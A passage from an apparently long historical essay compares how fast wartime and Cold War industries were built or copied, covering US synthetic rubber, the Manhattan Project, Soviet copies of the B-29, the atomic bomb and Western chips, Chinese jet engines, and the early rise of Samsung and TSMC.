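3. Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber built plants to combine the two into rubber, using royalty-free licences for the Buna patents.
4. Every plant made rubber to the same specification, so a tyre factory could use rubber from any of them.

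A company could therefore start building before its competitors had finished, without negotiating for each patent or developing its own product. In May 1942, mainly to save scarce materials, Rubber Reserve also chose a standard design for most of the plants that would combine the ingredients. It was a compromise between four companies' designs, and nobody had run a plant like it.

Four of these rubber plants were working by the end of 1942, and 15 by the end of 1943. The programme built 51 plants for about $700 million, including those that made ingredients. The table shows the output of GR-S, the American name for Buna S. The 1941 figure is for general-purpose rubber and comes from the American Chemical Society. The others come from the Polymer Science Learning Center (PSLC).

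| Year | GR-S, tons | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 231 | | |
| 1942 | 3,721 | 16 | 3 months |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 | 2 months |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 | 6 months |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 | 69 months |

The multiplier of 49 is far higher than any in the aircraft programme, but it mostly reflects how little rubber the country made in 1942. The time taken to reach volume production is more informative. The plan in September 1942 was to make 705,000 tons of Buna S a year, and the plants probably reached that rate late in 1944, about two and a half years after the companies agreed on the recipe. That is almost the same as the 31 months the Army Air Forces recorded for an average new aircraft assembly plant.

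Pooling the patents did less to spread know-how. Solo points out that one part-time adviser handled most technical exchanges about butadiene and styrene. A company could ask for information only if it already knew that another company had it. The royalty rules made this worse. The government paid each producer a fixed royalty per pound, which the producer had to share with the owners of any patented processes it used. Because the government covered producers' costs anyway, a company that adopted a competitor's better process could lose royalties and gain nothing.

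Even the tyre companies that needed to work with the new rubber had to wait for information on how to mix it. The War Production Board spent six weeks persuading Rubber Reserve to release this information, which did not reach all of the companies until September 1942.

### Alcohol, petroleum and the shortage of valves

The supply of butadiene held back the rubber plants. In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt appointed the financier Bernard Baruch and two university presidents, James Conant of Harvard and Karl Compton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to investigate. The *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942) listed the planned sources of butadiene by the amount of rubber each would support. Standard Oil's petroleum process was the largest source, supporting 283,000 tons of rubber a year. Alcohol came next with 242,000, and four smaller petroleum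 and natural gas projects made up the rest.

Alcohol was a recent addition to the plan, made after a congressional committee pressed for it. When the investigators asked Jones why it had been added so late, he replied, "I thought that all you could do with alcohol was to drink it."

The committee judged that all the chosen processes would eventually work. It advised the government to build without changing the plan further, even if better processes came along. It expected 400,000 tons of Buna S in 1943, but warned that a four-month delay could cut this to under 200,000. Actual output was about 182,000 tons.

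The alcohol plants did much better than the petroleum ones. In 1943 they supplied 82% of the butadiene, although they made up only about a third of the planned capacity. Standard Oil's process supplied at most 400 short tons, or 0.3%. The alcohol plants were simpler and needed less equipment, and at times they ran at more than twice their rated capacity. A Phillips Petroleum plant that used natural gas never got above 60% of its rated capacity in 1944. Butyl, a different synthetic rubber that Standard Oil had invented, did worst of all. The committee wanted about 60,000 tons of it in 1943 and got 1,373.

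The petroleum plants had technical problems, and they also had to compete with the aviation fuel programme for materials, equipment and staff. Refineries could turn the same petroleum gases into butadiene or into ingredients for high-octane petrol. Both programmes needed boilers, pumps, valves, heat exchangers, stainless steel and the oil industry's engineers. The armed forces wanted much of the same equipment. Early in 1943 the official who settled such disputes let the rubber programme go ahead with plants for 452,000 tons, which was 43.6% of what Baruch's committee had asked for, according to Time.

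Attempts to get round the shortages also caused delays. Supporters of one scheme proposed in February 1942 to convert idle refineries to make "quick butadiene". Refineries had spare capacity then, but work began nearly a year later, when most oil companies were overstretched. Several of the converted plants then had to replace their second-hand equipment with new machines.

Once there was enough synthetic rubber, other shortages limited the output of tyres. Most products still needed some natural rubber, and aeroplane tyres had to be made entirely of it. Mixing synthetic with natural rubber also took up to a third more labour, and from January to August 1944 the factories didn't have enough milling machines. Stocks of unused synthetic rubber grew from about 44,000 tons to 104,000 in the first half of the year, while natural rubber ran dangerously low.

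Solo concludes that, for the purposes of the war, nearly all the spending on petroleum butadiene was wasted. He calculates that the existing alcohol plants and a modest number of new ones could have met the highest wartime demand. This is partly hindsight, since nobody in 1942 knew that the alcohol plants would produce twice what their designers expected. But planners did know that the alcohol process was simpler and already worked abroad. Field agrees that concentrating on alcohol from the start would have been cheaper and faster, and doubts that the Allies could have invaded France in June 1944 without butadiene made from alcohol.

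Petroleum was the cheaper raw material in the long run, so it became the basis of the peacetime industry. The government closed the alcohol-based plant at Institute, West Virginia, in 1946, and Woomer records that Union Carbide bought much of it the next year to make other chemicals.

### The Manhattan Project builds before the research is finished

On 17 June 1942 Roosevelt approved building full-scale plants to make material for atomic bombs. Nobody had yet run a nuclear reactor or made enough plutonium to see. Scientists knew of several possible ways to get plutonium or enriched uranium but couldn't tell which would work first. Conant was also overseeing the atomic research, and in May he and his colleagues had recommended that the government pursue all of the methods.

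A chemical company would normally prove a process in the laboratory, build a small pilot plant, learn from its mistakes and only then design the full-scale plant. The Manhattan Project overlapped these steps. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took charge in September 1942 and quickly obtained the right to use the highest priority rating for materials. In December the first experimental reactor ran in Chicago, at a tiny fraction of the power a production reactor would need.

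The chemical company DuPont agreed to build the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It began work at Hanford, Washington, in March 1943. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, first ran that November, when construction at Hanford was well under way. The first production reactor started on 26 September 1944, 27 months after Roosevelt's decision, and two more had started by February 1945.

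Oak Ridge also had three plants for enriching uranium. The costs in the table run to the end of 1945 and come from *The New World* (1962), Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history.

| Plant | Main companies | Work began | First operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, uranium | Stone & Webster, Tennessee Eastman | February 1943 | November 1943 | $478 million |
| K-25, uranium | Kellex, J. A. Jones, Union Carbide | mid-1943 | January 1945 | $512 million |
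| S-50, uranium | H. K. Ferguson | July 1944 | September 1944 | $16 million |
| Hanford, plutonium | DuPont | March 1943 | September 1944 | $390 million |

Plants often started operating long before they produced useful output. Y-12's first production unit broke down within weeks, and its manufacturer had to rebuild major parts. A second unit started in January 1944, and the plant sent its first small shipments of enriched uranium to the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in March. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945, more than four months after the reactor started. By August 1945, Oak Ridge had delivered enough uranium for one bomb and Hanford had delivered enough plutonium for two, one tested in July and the other dropped on Nagasaki. The plants had taken about three years to produce kilograms of bomb material.

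The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, and more than four-fifths of that went to Oak Ridge and Hanford. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, took 4%, and separate research and development took another 4%. Employment peaked at about 129,000 people in June 1944, and roughly two-thirds of them were construction workers. About 45,000 people were building Hanford that summer.

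#### What the parallel routes cost

Starting several plants before anyone knew which would work saved time, but some of the money bought very little. The government dropped one enrichment method in late 1942, before building a plant for it. It also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case the chosen reactor design failed, but the Hanford reactors never used heavy water. The S-50 plant took about three months to build, but it had trouble with leaks and probably sped up the first uranium bomb by only a week or so.

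Construction of K-25, the largest gamble, began before engineers had a satisfactory version of its most important component. In January 1944 Groves abandoned the version that an Illinois factory was preparing to make and had the factory re-equipped to make another. K-25 didn't produce useful amounts of enriched uranium until the spring of 1945 or reach full operation until around the end of the war. No uranium plant could have met the schedule alone, so in 1945 the managers used all three together, passing partly enriched material from one to another.

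After the war K-25 proved much cheaper to run than Y-12, and most of Y-12's production units had closed by the end of 1946. In both the uranium and rubber programmes, the process that supplied the war effort was expensive to run and soon obsolete, while the one that lasted arrived late. A planner who could build only one process would have had to choose between speed and long-run cost, without knowing for certain which process would be faster and which would be cheaper to run.

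Parallel routes only save time if they don't take equipment from each other. The Manhattan Project's priority rating usually got it what it needed, which left less for other war work, but the rubber programme had a weaker claim on materials. No other programme could use a pump that went to a petroleum plant in 1943, and the plant might produce nothing until 1944.

### Were these industries built from nothing?

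People involved in the rubber programme described it almost in those terms. Wilson wrote of an "entirely new source of supply", and Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph* claimed that experts had squeezed ten years of development into two, with little but small laboratory experiments to guide them. That description fits Standard Oil's butadiene process, which produced almost nothing in 1943. It fits poorly with the rubber itself, which had been developed in Germany, and with butadiene from alcohol, which the Soviet Union already made on an industrial scale. In February 1942 the Soviet government offered to exchange full information about its methods. Baruch's committee found that American officials hadn't taken up the offer, and it could get no satisfactory explanation.

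The new parts of the rubber industry were mainly the large butadiene plants and the factories that combined the ingredients. The oil refineries, distilleries, styrene producers and tyre factories already existed, as did surplus grain for the alcohol and companies experienced in building chemical plants.

The Manhattan Project had a better claim to novelty. No industry had made plutonium before, and its plants had to handle dangerously radioactive material by remote control. Enriching uranium on an industrial scale was new too. But most of what went into the plants came from existing industries:

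- **Electricity.** Oak Ridge drew on the dams of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and Hanford on the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams. The government had built these for other purposes, and they were generating power before Roosevelt's decision. K-25 also got a large power station of its own.
- **Machinery.** General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers made equipment for Y-12. Chrysler made large components for K-25 in Detroit.
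- **Uranium.** A Belgian mining company had shipped about 1,200 tons of rich ore from the Congo to New York in 1940. The Army bought it in September 1942 from a warehouse on Staten Island.
- **Metal.** Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent Y-12 more than 14,000 tons of silver to use in its place.
- **Companies.** Union Carbide made butadiene from alcohol and ran K-25. M. W. Kellogg, whose subsidiary Kellex designed K-25, was an oil-refinery engineering company that also took part in the butadiene programme.

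DuPont may have been the hardest of these to replace. It had taken nylon from a laboratory discovery to commercial production in the 1930s and had been building explosives plants for the government since 1940. It already had designers, buyers, construction managers and operators who had worked together on unfamiliar processes. The physicists in Chicago understood reactors far better, and some of them thought DuPont's caution was slowing the project down.

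The first Hanford reactor tested that view. Its power began to fall soon after it started, and within about a day it had shut down. A by-product of the nuclear reaction was interfering with it in a way nobody had allowed for. But DuPont's engineers had insisted on room for about a third more fuel than the physicists' design required, in case of unexpected problems. Loading the extra fuel solved the problem, so DuPont didn't have to rebuild the reactor.

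## Soviet copies of the B-29, the atomic bomb and Western chips

At the end of the Second World War the Soviet Union had no modern heavy bomber and no atomic bomb. It copied both from the United States, and from the 1960s it copied Western computers and chips too. Its version of the B-29 flew 23 months after Stalin ordered it, and its first atomic bomb took four years. In the 1980s, after two decades of copying, its chips were still about five years behind.

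A country that has stolen a good design still has to make the thing, much like a company whose AI has just produced one.

### The Tu-4 bomber

The B-29 was the most advanced American bomber of the war. It had pressurised crew compartments, and its gunners aimed the turrets remotely through analogue computers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) puts the cost of the American programme at about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project.

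The United States turned down Soviet requests for the B-29. In July 1944, a pilot landed a damaged B-29 at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* describes two more landings in November by crews short of fuel. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war with Japan, so it kept all three aircraft. It also salvaged parts from a fourth that had crashed.

Stalin assigned the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. The dates below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and from Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, a history based partly on the memoirs of Tupolev's colleague Leonid Kerber.

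| Date | Event | Months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 1945 | Stalin orders the copy | 0 |
| Late summer 1946 | Full-scale mock-up ready | about 14 |
| 28 February 1947 | First Tu-4 leaves the factory | 20 |
| 19 May 1947 | First flight | 23 |
| 1948–49 | Full production and operational service | 30–54 |

Copying the B-29 helped the Soviet Union build its first Tu-4 sooner, but it did less to speed up mass production. The Americans had delivered their 500th B-29 four years after starting the design. In 1950, about five years after Stalin ordered the copy, the Soviet Union had fewer than 300 Tu-4s in its bomber regiments. It eventually built about 850. Soviet industry was recovering from an invasion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, but having three finished aircraft to study didn't make up for that disadvantage.

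#### How the copying worked

Tupolev's team took one B-29 apart, grounded another for reference and kept the third flying. They measured, photographed and weighed each of the roughly 105,000 parts and analysed its material. A thousand draughtsmen produced 40,000 drawings. The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organisations. CBS News' *Piece By Piece* reports that the design work took one year and that the first aircraft appeared in the second.

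Stalin insisted on an exact copy, which was sensible because if one supplier changed a part, the parts around it might have to change too, and the changes could spread through the aircraft. Some suppliers wanted to use their own products, and Tupolev would rather have built his own bomber, which Stalin had cancelled. The rule ended most of these arguments. It also led to needless copying, such as reproducing a repair patch on the fuselage, because nobody wanted to explain a difference to the secret police.

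Each ministry appointed an official, often a deputy minister, who had to answer for missed deadlines to Lavrentiy Beria, the former secret police chief who oversaw the project for Stalin. Tupolev's dispatcher filled out four cards for every part on order, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the supplier's ministry and the factory. Many people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week.

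#### What Soviet industry could not copy

Most of the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills couldn't roll sheet to that thickness. Engineers had to work out how strong each panel needed to be and choose a metric sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. They did this well enough that the finished Tu-4 weighed only about 1% more than a B-29.

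The engines were easier. Since the 1930s, Soviet factories had built engines under licence from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines. Tupolev used a Soviet engine descended from those designs, which produced 2,300 horsepower, compared with 2,200 for the B-29's engine. He also replaced the American machine guns with Soviet cannon.

Electronics were much harder, because the gun control system used many switches and circuits that Soviet industry had never made. A team under I. I. Toropov reproduced the system, which surprised even Tupolev. The radar had to differ from the original, and the radio was copied from a newer American set, from bombers that the United States had supplied during the war. No Soviet factory could make tyres big enough for the landing gear, so agents bought them on the war surplus market in the West.

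The programme therefore had to improve a long list of supplier industries:

- aluminium and other alloys
- plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants
- radar, radios and gun-control computers
- instruments, wiring and electric motors
- tyres and landing gear

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Tu-4 programme's most important result was the modernisation of the whole Soviet aircraft industry, down to the smallest parts supplier. The bomber itself had a short career. Early Tu-4s had overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend. The Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, and jet fighters had made it obsolete by the early 1950s.

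### The atomic bomb

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership put Beria in charge of a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had led a small research effort since 1943, became the programme's scientific director. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Soviet spies had supplied a lot of information about the American project, and the whole world knew the bomb worked. The Soviet programme still took 11 months longer than the American one, counting the American one from Roosevelt's approval of full-scale plants in June 1942.

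| Step | United States, months from June 1942 | Soviet Union, months from August 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor runs | 6 | 16 |
| First production reactor runs | 27 | 34 |
| First test | 37 | 48 |

The Soviet Union fell about ten months behind the American pace before its first experimental reactor ran in December 1946. It then took about 18 months to start its first production reactor, compared with 22 for the Americans. It later lost ground again, partly because corrosion forced it to shut down the production reactor in early 1949.

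#### Why the first reactor was late

The early delay came mainly from a shortage of materials. A reactor of this type needed tens of tonnes of uranium and hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite. In 1945 the Soviet Union had hardly any uranium, little idea of how much it could mine, and no factory that made graphite pure enough.

David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the programme, describes how Soviet scientists searched occupied Germany and found more than 100 tonnes of uranium oxide. Kurchatov later said the find had saved about a year. German specialists under the chemist Nikolaus Riehl helped set up uranium metal production at a factory near Moscow.

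To secure a lasting supply of uranium, the government opened or expanded mines in Central Asia, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. In 1950 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people worked on the Soviet programme, most of them in mining. Prisoners did much of the construction.

American officials had expected a shortage of uranium to delay the Soviet bomb for much longer. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, largely because he believed it had no good ore. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first test. The forecasters underestimated what a government could do if it was willing to spend almost anything and force people to work.

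#### What the spies contributed

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other agents told the Soviet Union which methods the Americans had chosen. The American government also published a general account of its project, the Smyth report, in August 1945. With this information, Soviet scientists tried fewer dead ends than the Americans had. Beria insisted that the first bomb follow the American design, although Soviet physicists were working on a design they thought was better. They tested theirs in 1951.

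Beria also suspected the intelligence might be a deception, so Soviet scientists repeated many of the measurements. They could do this because Soviet nuclear physics was already strong. Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich had published work on chain reactions before the war, and in 1940 two of Kurchatov's colleagues had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. A country without such people would have had trouble judging the stolen documents and even more trouble using them.

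Holloway concludes that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. On that estimate, espionage saved two or three years at most. The four years it still took were spent mostly on building and staffing mines, factories and reactors. The Soviet uranium enrichment plant is further evidence that information wasn't the main limit. Soviet scientists knew which method the Americans had used, but the plant didn't work properly until after the 1949 test.

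In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi pointed out that later nuclear programmes had generally taken longer than the Manhattan Project, although the first was supposed to be the hardest. Britain took 69 months, from January 1947 to October 1952, despite employing scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. MacKenzie and Spinardi see this as a sign that each country had to acquire much of the know-how through its own practice. But Britain also spent far less than the United States and gave its programme a lower priority, which could also explain why it took longer.

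### Computers and chips

The Soviet Union began close behind the United States in microelectronics. It made its first integrated circuits (several electronic components on one piece of material) in 1962, about four years after the first American one. That year the government also approved a new microelectronics centre at Zelenograd, outside Moscow.

Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022) describes how copying Western chips became Soviet policy. Boris Malin, an engineer, returned from a year of study in Pennsylvania with one of Texas Instruments' early chips. Alexander Shokin, who ran the Soviet electronics industry, told his engineers to copy it exactly and gave them three months.

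In December 1967, the Soviet government decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the best Soviet computer of the time, objected. But a good argument for copying IBM was that compatible computers could run the huge amount of software already written for IBM's machines.

*The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers* (1978), by N. C. Davis and Seymour Goodman, reports that the first of the new Soviet machines appeared in 1972, seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360. By then IBM was selling its next generation of computers.

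Estimates of the Soviet lag in chips vary with the date and the type of chip. In *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public report, the CIA judged that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from around ten years in the mid-1970s to between four and six. It attributed the change to purchases and thefts of Western equipment. The report also argued for stricter export controls, so the CIA had a reason to emphasise how much the stolen technology had helped. Miller cites another 1985 CIA study, which found that Soviet factories regularly produced copies of Intel and Motorola processors about five years after the originals.

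#### Why a chip is hard to copy

Engineers can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph its circuits under a microscope. This shows them the layout, but not how hot the furnace was, how long each step took or how pure the gases were. Miller compares it to stealing a cake, since the thief still wouldn't know how to bake one. A factory may need hundreds of steps to make a chip, and an error in any of them can ruin it.

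Impure materials were a persistent problem for the Soviet industry. Chipmaking requires extremely clean silicon, chemicals, gases, water and air, each from a different supplier. The effect on yield gets worse as chips get bigger, as a standard approximation shows:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the chip's area and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit area. The table compares two imaginary factories.

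| Chip area | Yield with 1 defect per cm² | Yield with 5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 cm² | 78% | 29% |
| 1 cm² | 37% | 0.7% |

The cleaner factory gets 2.7 times as many working small chips from the same silicon, but 55 times as many large ones. So a country with dirty materials might make simple chips at a tolerable cost but fail at the next generation, even with a perfect copy of the layout.

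Low yields made chips expensive. East Germany, a Soviet ally that was also copying Western memory chips, spent more than 500 marks making each 256-kilobit chip in the late 1980s, when the world price was a few West German marks.

Soviet-made equipment was also poor, and Western governments restricted exports of Western equipment. Soviet agents bought machines through front companies, but these came without the maker's engineers, and spare parts were hard to get. Meanwhile, American chipmakers were selling millions of chips for calculators and computers, which gave them money and practice. Soviet chip factories had less of both because they mainly served the armed forces.

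#### The same delay, with different results

The Soviet Union was about four to five years behind in all three cases, but the delay mattered more in some than in others. The B-29 entered combat in June 1944, and the Tu-4, its Soviet copy, became operational in 1948 or 1949. The Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one, and the Soviet copies of Western processors came about five years after the originals.

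The Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one, but a few bombs were still enough to change how other countries behaved. The Tu-4 was out of date sooner, but for several years it gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver a bomb. A five-year lag mattered much more in chips. If the number of components on the best chips doubles every two years, a five-year-old chip has less than a fifth as many as a new one. As soon as Soviet engineers had copied one generation, they had to start again on the next, often with new materials and machines.

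Stalin could also accept almost any price for a bomb or a bomber. But chips are useful in proportion to how many a country can afford, so a factory that made a few good ones at great expense had not really reproduced the Western industry.

### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying has become harder, at least for advanced weapons. Many scholars had assumed that a country behind the frontier could catch up cheaply by using other countries' research. Gilli and Gilli reply that catching up this way depends on two conditions, which growing complexity has made harder to meet.

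The first condition is that the imitator can use what it learns. It needs suitable laboratories, machines, test facilities and experienced people, which the article calls "absorptive capacity". The Soviet Union, for instance, got information from a spy ring about how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but its milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. It solved this in the early 1980s by illegally buying better machines from Japan and Norway.

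The second condition is that knowledge can be transferred. Gilli and Gilli argue that much of it is now tacit and spread across large organisations, so no single document or defector can convey all of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, for example. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. In the 2000s the United States had to resume making a material for its nuclear warheads that it had last produced in the 1980s. Few records survived and most of the staff had gone, so the effort took ten years and more than $90 million.

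Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two cases. The British battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made every existing battleship obsolete, but Germany matched it within three to five years. China began work on a stealth fighter, the J-20, in the late 1990s. China had stolen large amounts of data about American stealth aircraft, obtained wreckage of one that crashed in Serbia, and bought technology from Russia and Israel. The J-20 entered service in 2017, about 20 years after work began, roughly as long as the Americans had needed for the F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 even then.

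#### Chinese jet engines

Some of the article's best evidence comes from engines. The turbine blades of a modern fighter engine work in gas that is hotter than the melting point of their metal. They survive because of special alloys, internal cooling channels and casting methods that make each blade a single crystal. As with a chip, taking an engine apart doesn't reveal how to make its blades. Testing endurance is also slow. Running an engine for 1,000 hours takes six weeks without a break, and if it fails, engineers have to find out why, change the engine and start again.

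China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. At one point its copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed engine overhauls every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original. The WS-15, a more powerful engine intended for the J-20 fighter, exploded in a ground test in 2015. Three of the four J-20s that flew at the Zhuhai air show in 2018 had Russian engines.

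In 2021, two years after Gilli and Gilli quoted experts who saw poor prospects of narrowing the gap soon, a J-20 with Chinese engines appeared at the Zhuhai show, according to *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth fighters* (Li, 2026). China is also replacing the Russian engines on its carrier fighter, the J-15, as Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026) reports. Weak engines had limited the original J-15 to half a load of fuel or four missiles when it took off from a carrier.

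The upgraded J-20A flew at a rehearsal for the Zhuhai show on 4 December 2026. *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (Newdick, 2026) traces the aircraft's prototypes to late 2022 and describes a fast-growing J-20 fleet. The move to the WS-15 engine isn't finished. *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (Jutarnji list, 2026) treats that move and how quickly the new aircraft will reach combat units as the main open questions.

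So China learned to make usable fighter engines sooner than the article suggested, though it still took decades, because work on its first modern fighter engine began in the 1980s. This history is stronger evidence that engines are hard to copy than that the gap would last.

#### Replies to Gilli and Gilli

The article's targets included Michael Horowitz's earlier view that specific technologies aren't difficult to copy. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh both responded in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019). Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, replied in The Diplomat. One of his objections is that China may trail the United States in stealth but is ahead of everyone else (*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, 2019). Several of those other countries had much more experience of building advanced aircraft, so if China overtook them,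 copying probably helped it a good deal, even though it didn't bring China level with the United States.

Different starting points also weaken the comparison between Germany and China. Gilli and Gilli chose China as a case where copying should have been easy, because it had faster growth, a bigger budget and better access to foreign technology. But Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, and Krupp made some of the world's best armour and guns. China in the 1990s was poor and had built combat aircraft only to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference in speed must come from this, and two cases can't show how much.

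The Tu-4 also fits poorly with one part of the argument. Gilli and Gilli measure complexity partly by the number of components, which they say rose from hundreds in a combat aircraft of the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The B-29 already had about 105,000 parts, yet the Soviet Union had a copy flying in under two years. A skilled engineer could measure most of those parts, and a good workshop could make them. A chip or a turbine blade has far fewer parts, but much of what makes it work comes from a manufacturing process that isn't apparent from the finished object.

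## Samsung and TSMC: catching up with foreign help

South Korea and Taiwan entered the chip industry more than ten years after the Soviet Union, but they could openly buy much of what Soviet agents had to steal. Foreign companies sold them designs, machines and training, and foreign customers bought their chips. South Korea's Samsung became the world's largest maker of memory chips about ten years after it decided to make them. Taiwan's TSMC took more than 30 years to overtake Intel, the American company that had long led in making processors.

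### Samsung's first memory chips

Samsung got into chips by rescuing a struggling company. Kang Ki-Dong, an engineer who had worked at Motorola, moved a small production line for watch chips from California to South Korea and ran short of money within months of starting it. Samsung's managers didn't want to invest, but its founder, Lee Byung-chul, and his son bought a stake with their own money in December 1974, according to a history on SemiWiki. For the next eight years Samsung made fairly simple chips, mostly for its own products.

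The rest of the country's industry mainly assembled chips for foreign companies. Making the circuits themselves accounted for only 4.3% of South Korean semiconductor production in 1983, according to Kim (1997) in *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics*.

In February 1983 Lee decided to invest heavily in dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the chips that hold a computer's working data. Samsung had spent a year studying the idea. The DRAM market was large, and because the design was fairly simple, companies competed mainly on how well they manufactured it. Japanese companies had also shown that a latecomer could succeed.

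Samsung wanted to start with the 64K chip, which stored about 65,000 bits. Hitachi, Motorola, NEC, Texas Instruments and Toshiba refused to license a design to Samsung. Micron, a smaller American company, agreed in June 1983, and Zytrex, also American, licensed a production process to Samsung. Samsung still had to learn to print features 2.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, half the width it was used to.

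Samsung had a working 64K chip by November 1983, nine months after Lee's decision. Asia Economy's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?* dates this to 1 December, and says the first memory plant, at Giheung, was completed on 17 May 1984. Moon's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years* reports that Samsung built the plant in six months, when two or three years was usual. Samsung began selling the chips in September 1984, 19 months after the decision.

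Samsung had few engineers who knew this kind of work, so in 1983 it opened a subsidiary in Silicon Valley to recruit and train more. The subsidiary also developed products for Samsung's factory in South Korea. By July 1985 it had used reverse engineering to design a 256K chip, which freed Samsung from paying Micron for that generation. Later recruits from the United States included Chin Dae-je, who worked on the 16M chip, and Hwang Chang-gyu, a researcher at Stanford. Asia Economy's *From Kim Kwang-ho to Kim Ki-nam* credits Hwang with developing the 256M chip within five years of joining.

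### How the gap closed

Each generation of DRAM stored four times as much as the one before. Chin gave reporters the lags in the table, which appear in The Moscow Times' *Samsung Unveils New Chip* (1994).

| Chip | First working Samsung chip | Samsung's lag behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 64K | November 1983 | about 5 years |
| 256K | October 1984, to Micron's design | not given |
| 1M | 1985 | 2 years |
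| 4M | February 1988 | 6 months |
| 16M | 1990 | not given |
| 64M | August 1992 | ahead |
| 256M | August 1994 | ahead |

By Chin's figures, Samsung made almost 14 years of the leaders' progress in under nine years, a little more than one and a half times their pace.

The dates are less exact than they look, because companies choose when to announce that a chip works. ETRI, the state institute that coordinated some of the development, dates the 4M chip a year later than Kim does. Samsung (2012) calls its 256K chip the industry's first but also names Intel, Fujitsu and NEC as companies that made one. A working sample also comes well before mass production. When Samsung announced its 256M chip in 1994, it wasn't yet selling the 64M chip it had developed two years earlier, because customers still wanted 16M chips.

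### Who paid for the losses

Samsung entered the market just as prices collapsed. A 64K chip sold for about $3 in mid-1984 and 30 cents a year later, after demand for personal computers weakened and Japanese companies cut their prices. By the end of 1986 Samsung had lost about 200 billion won, or $250 million, on chips. It kept building anyway, and in 1984 and 1985 its investment in chips was about three times its chip sales.

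Few companies could have borrowed enough to do this. Samsung is a chaebol, a group of companies in many industries controlled by one family, so it could use money from its telecommunications and consumer electronics businesses.

A trade dispute then helped Samsung recover. In 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement to stop Japanese companies from selling chips too cheaply. The next year, under further American pressure, Japan cut production of 256K chips just as American computer makers needed more of them. Most American chipmakers had already given up DRAM, so buyers turned to South Korea. Kim cites a study that found Samsung earned back five years of investment within a year. Asia Economy's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success* credits the personal computer boom, but strong demand wouldn't have raised prices as much if Japanese factories had been free to meet it.

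Hyundai, another chaebol, started in the same year with plenty of money but no experience in electronics. It chose a more difficult kind of memory chip and couldn't get an acceptable yield until the end of 1985. After switching to DRAM, it licensed a 256K design from a small American company and got a yield below 30%. It learned a lot from making 256K chips for Texas Instruments under contract, and first made a profit in 1988. Samsung, despite its head start, had recovered at about the same time, so when each company became profitable probably depended more on the shortage than on technical skill.

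### Taiwan buys an old process

Taiwan's government set up the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973. The next year Pan Wen-yuan, a research director at the American electronics company RCA, advised the economics minister to bring chipmaking to Taiwan. According to Inkstone's *How Taiwan became a global force in chip production* (2019), he estimated that this would take $10 million and four years.

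ITRI signed a ten-year contract with RCA in March 1976. According to ISDP (2025), the contract covered chip design, photomasks (the templates for printing circuits), production, packaging, testing and factory management. ITRI sent engineers to RCA for a year. One group studied design in New Jersey, and others studied production processes, quality control and equipment in Ohio, California and Florida. Meanwhile, ITRI built a demonstration plant in Taiwan.

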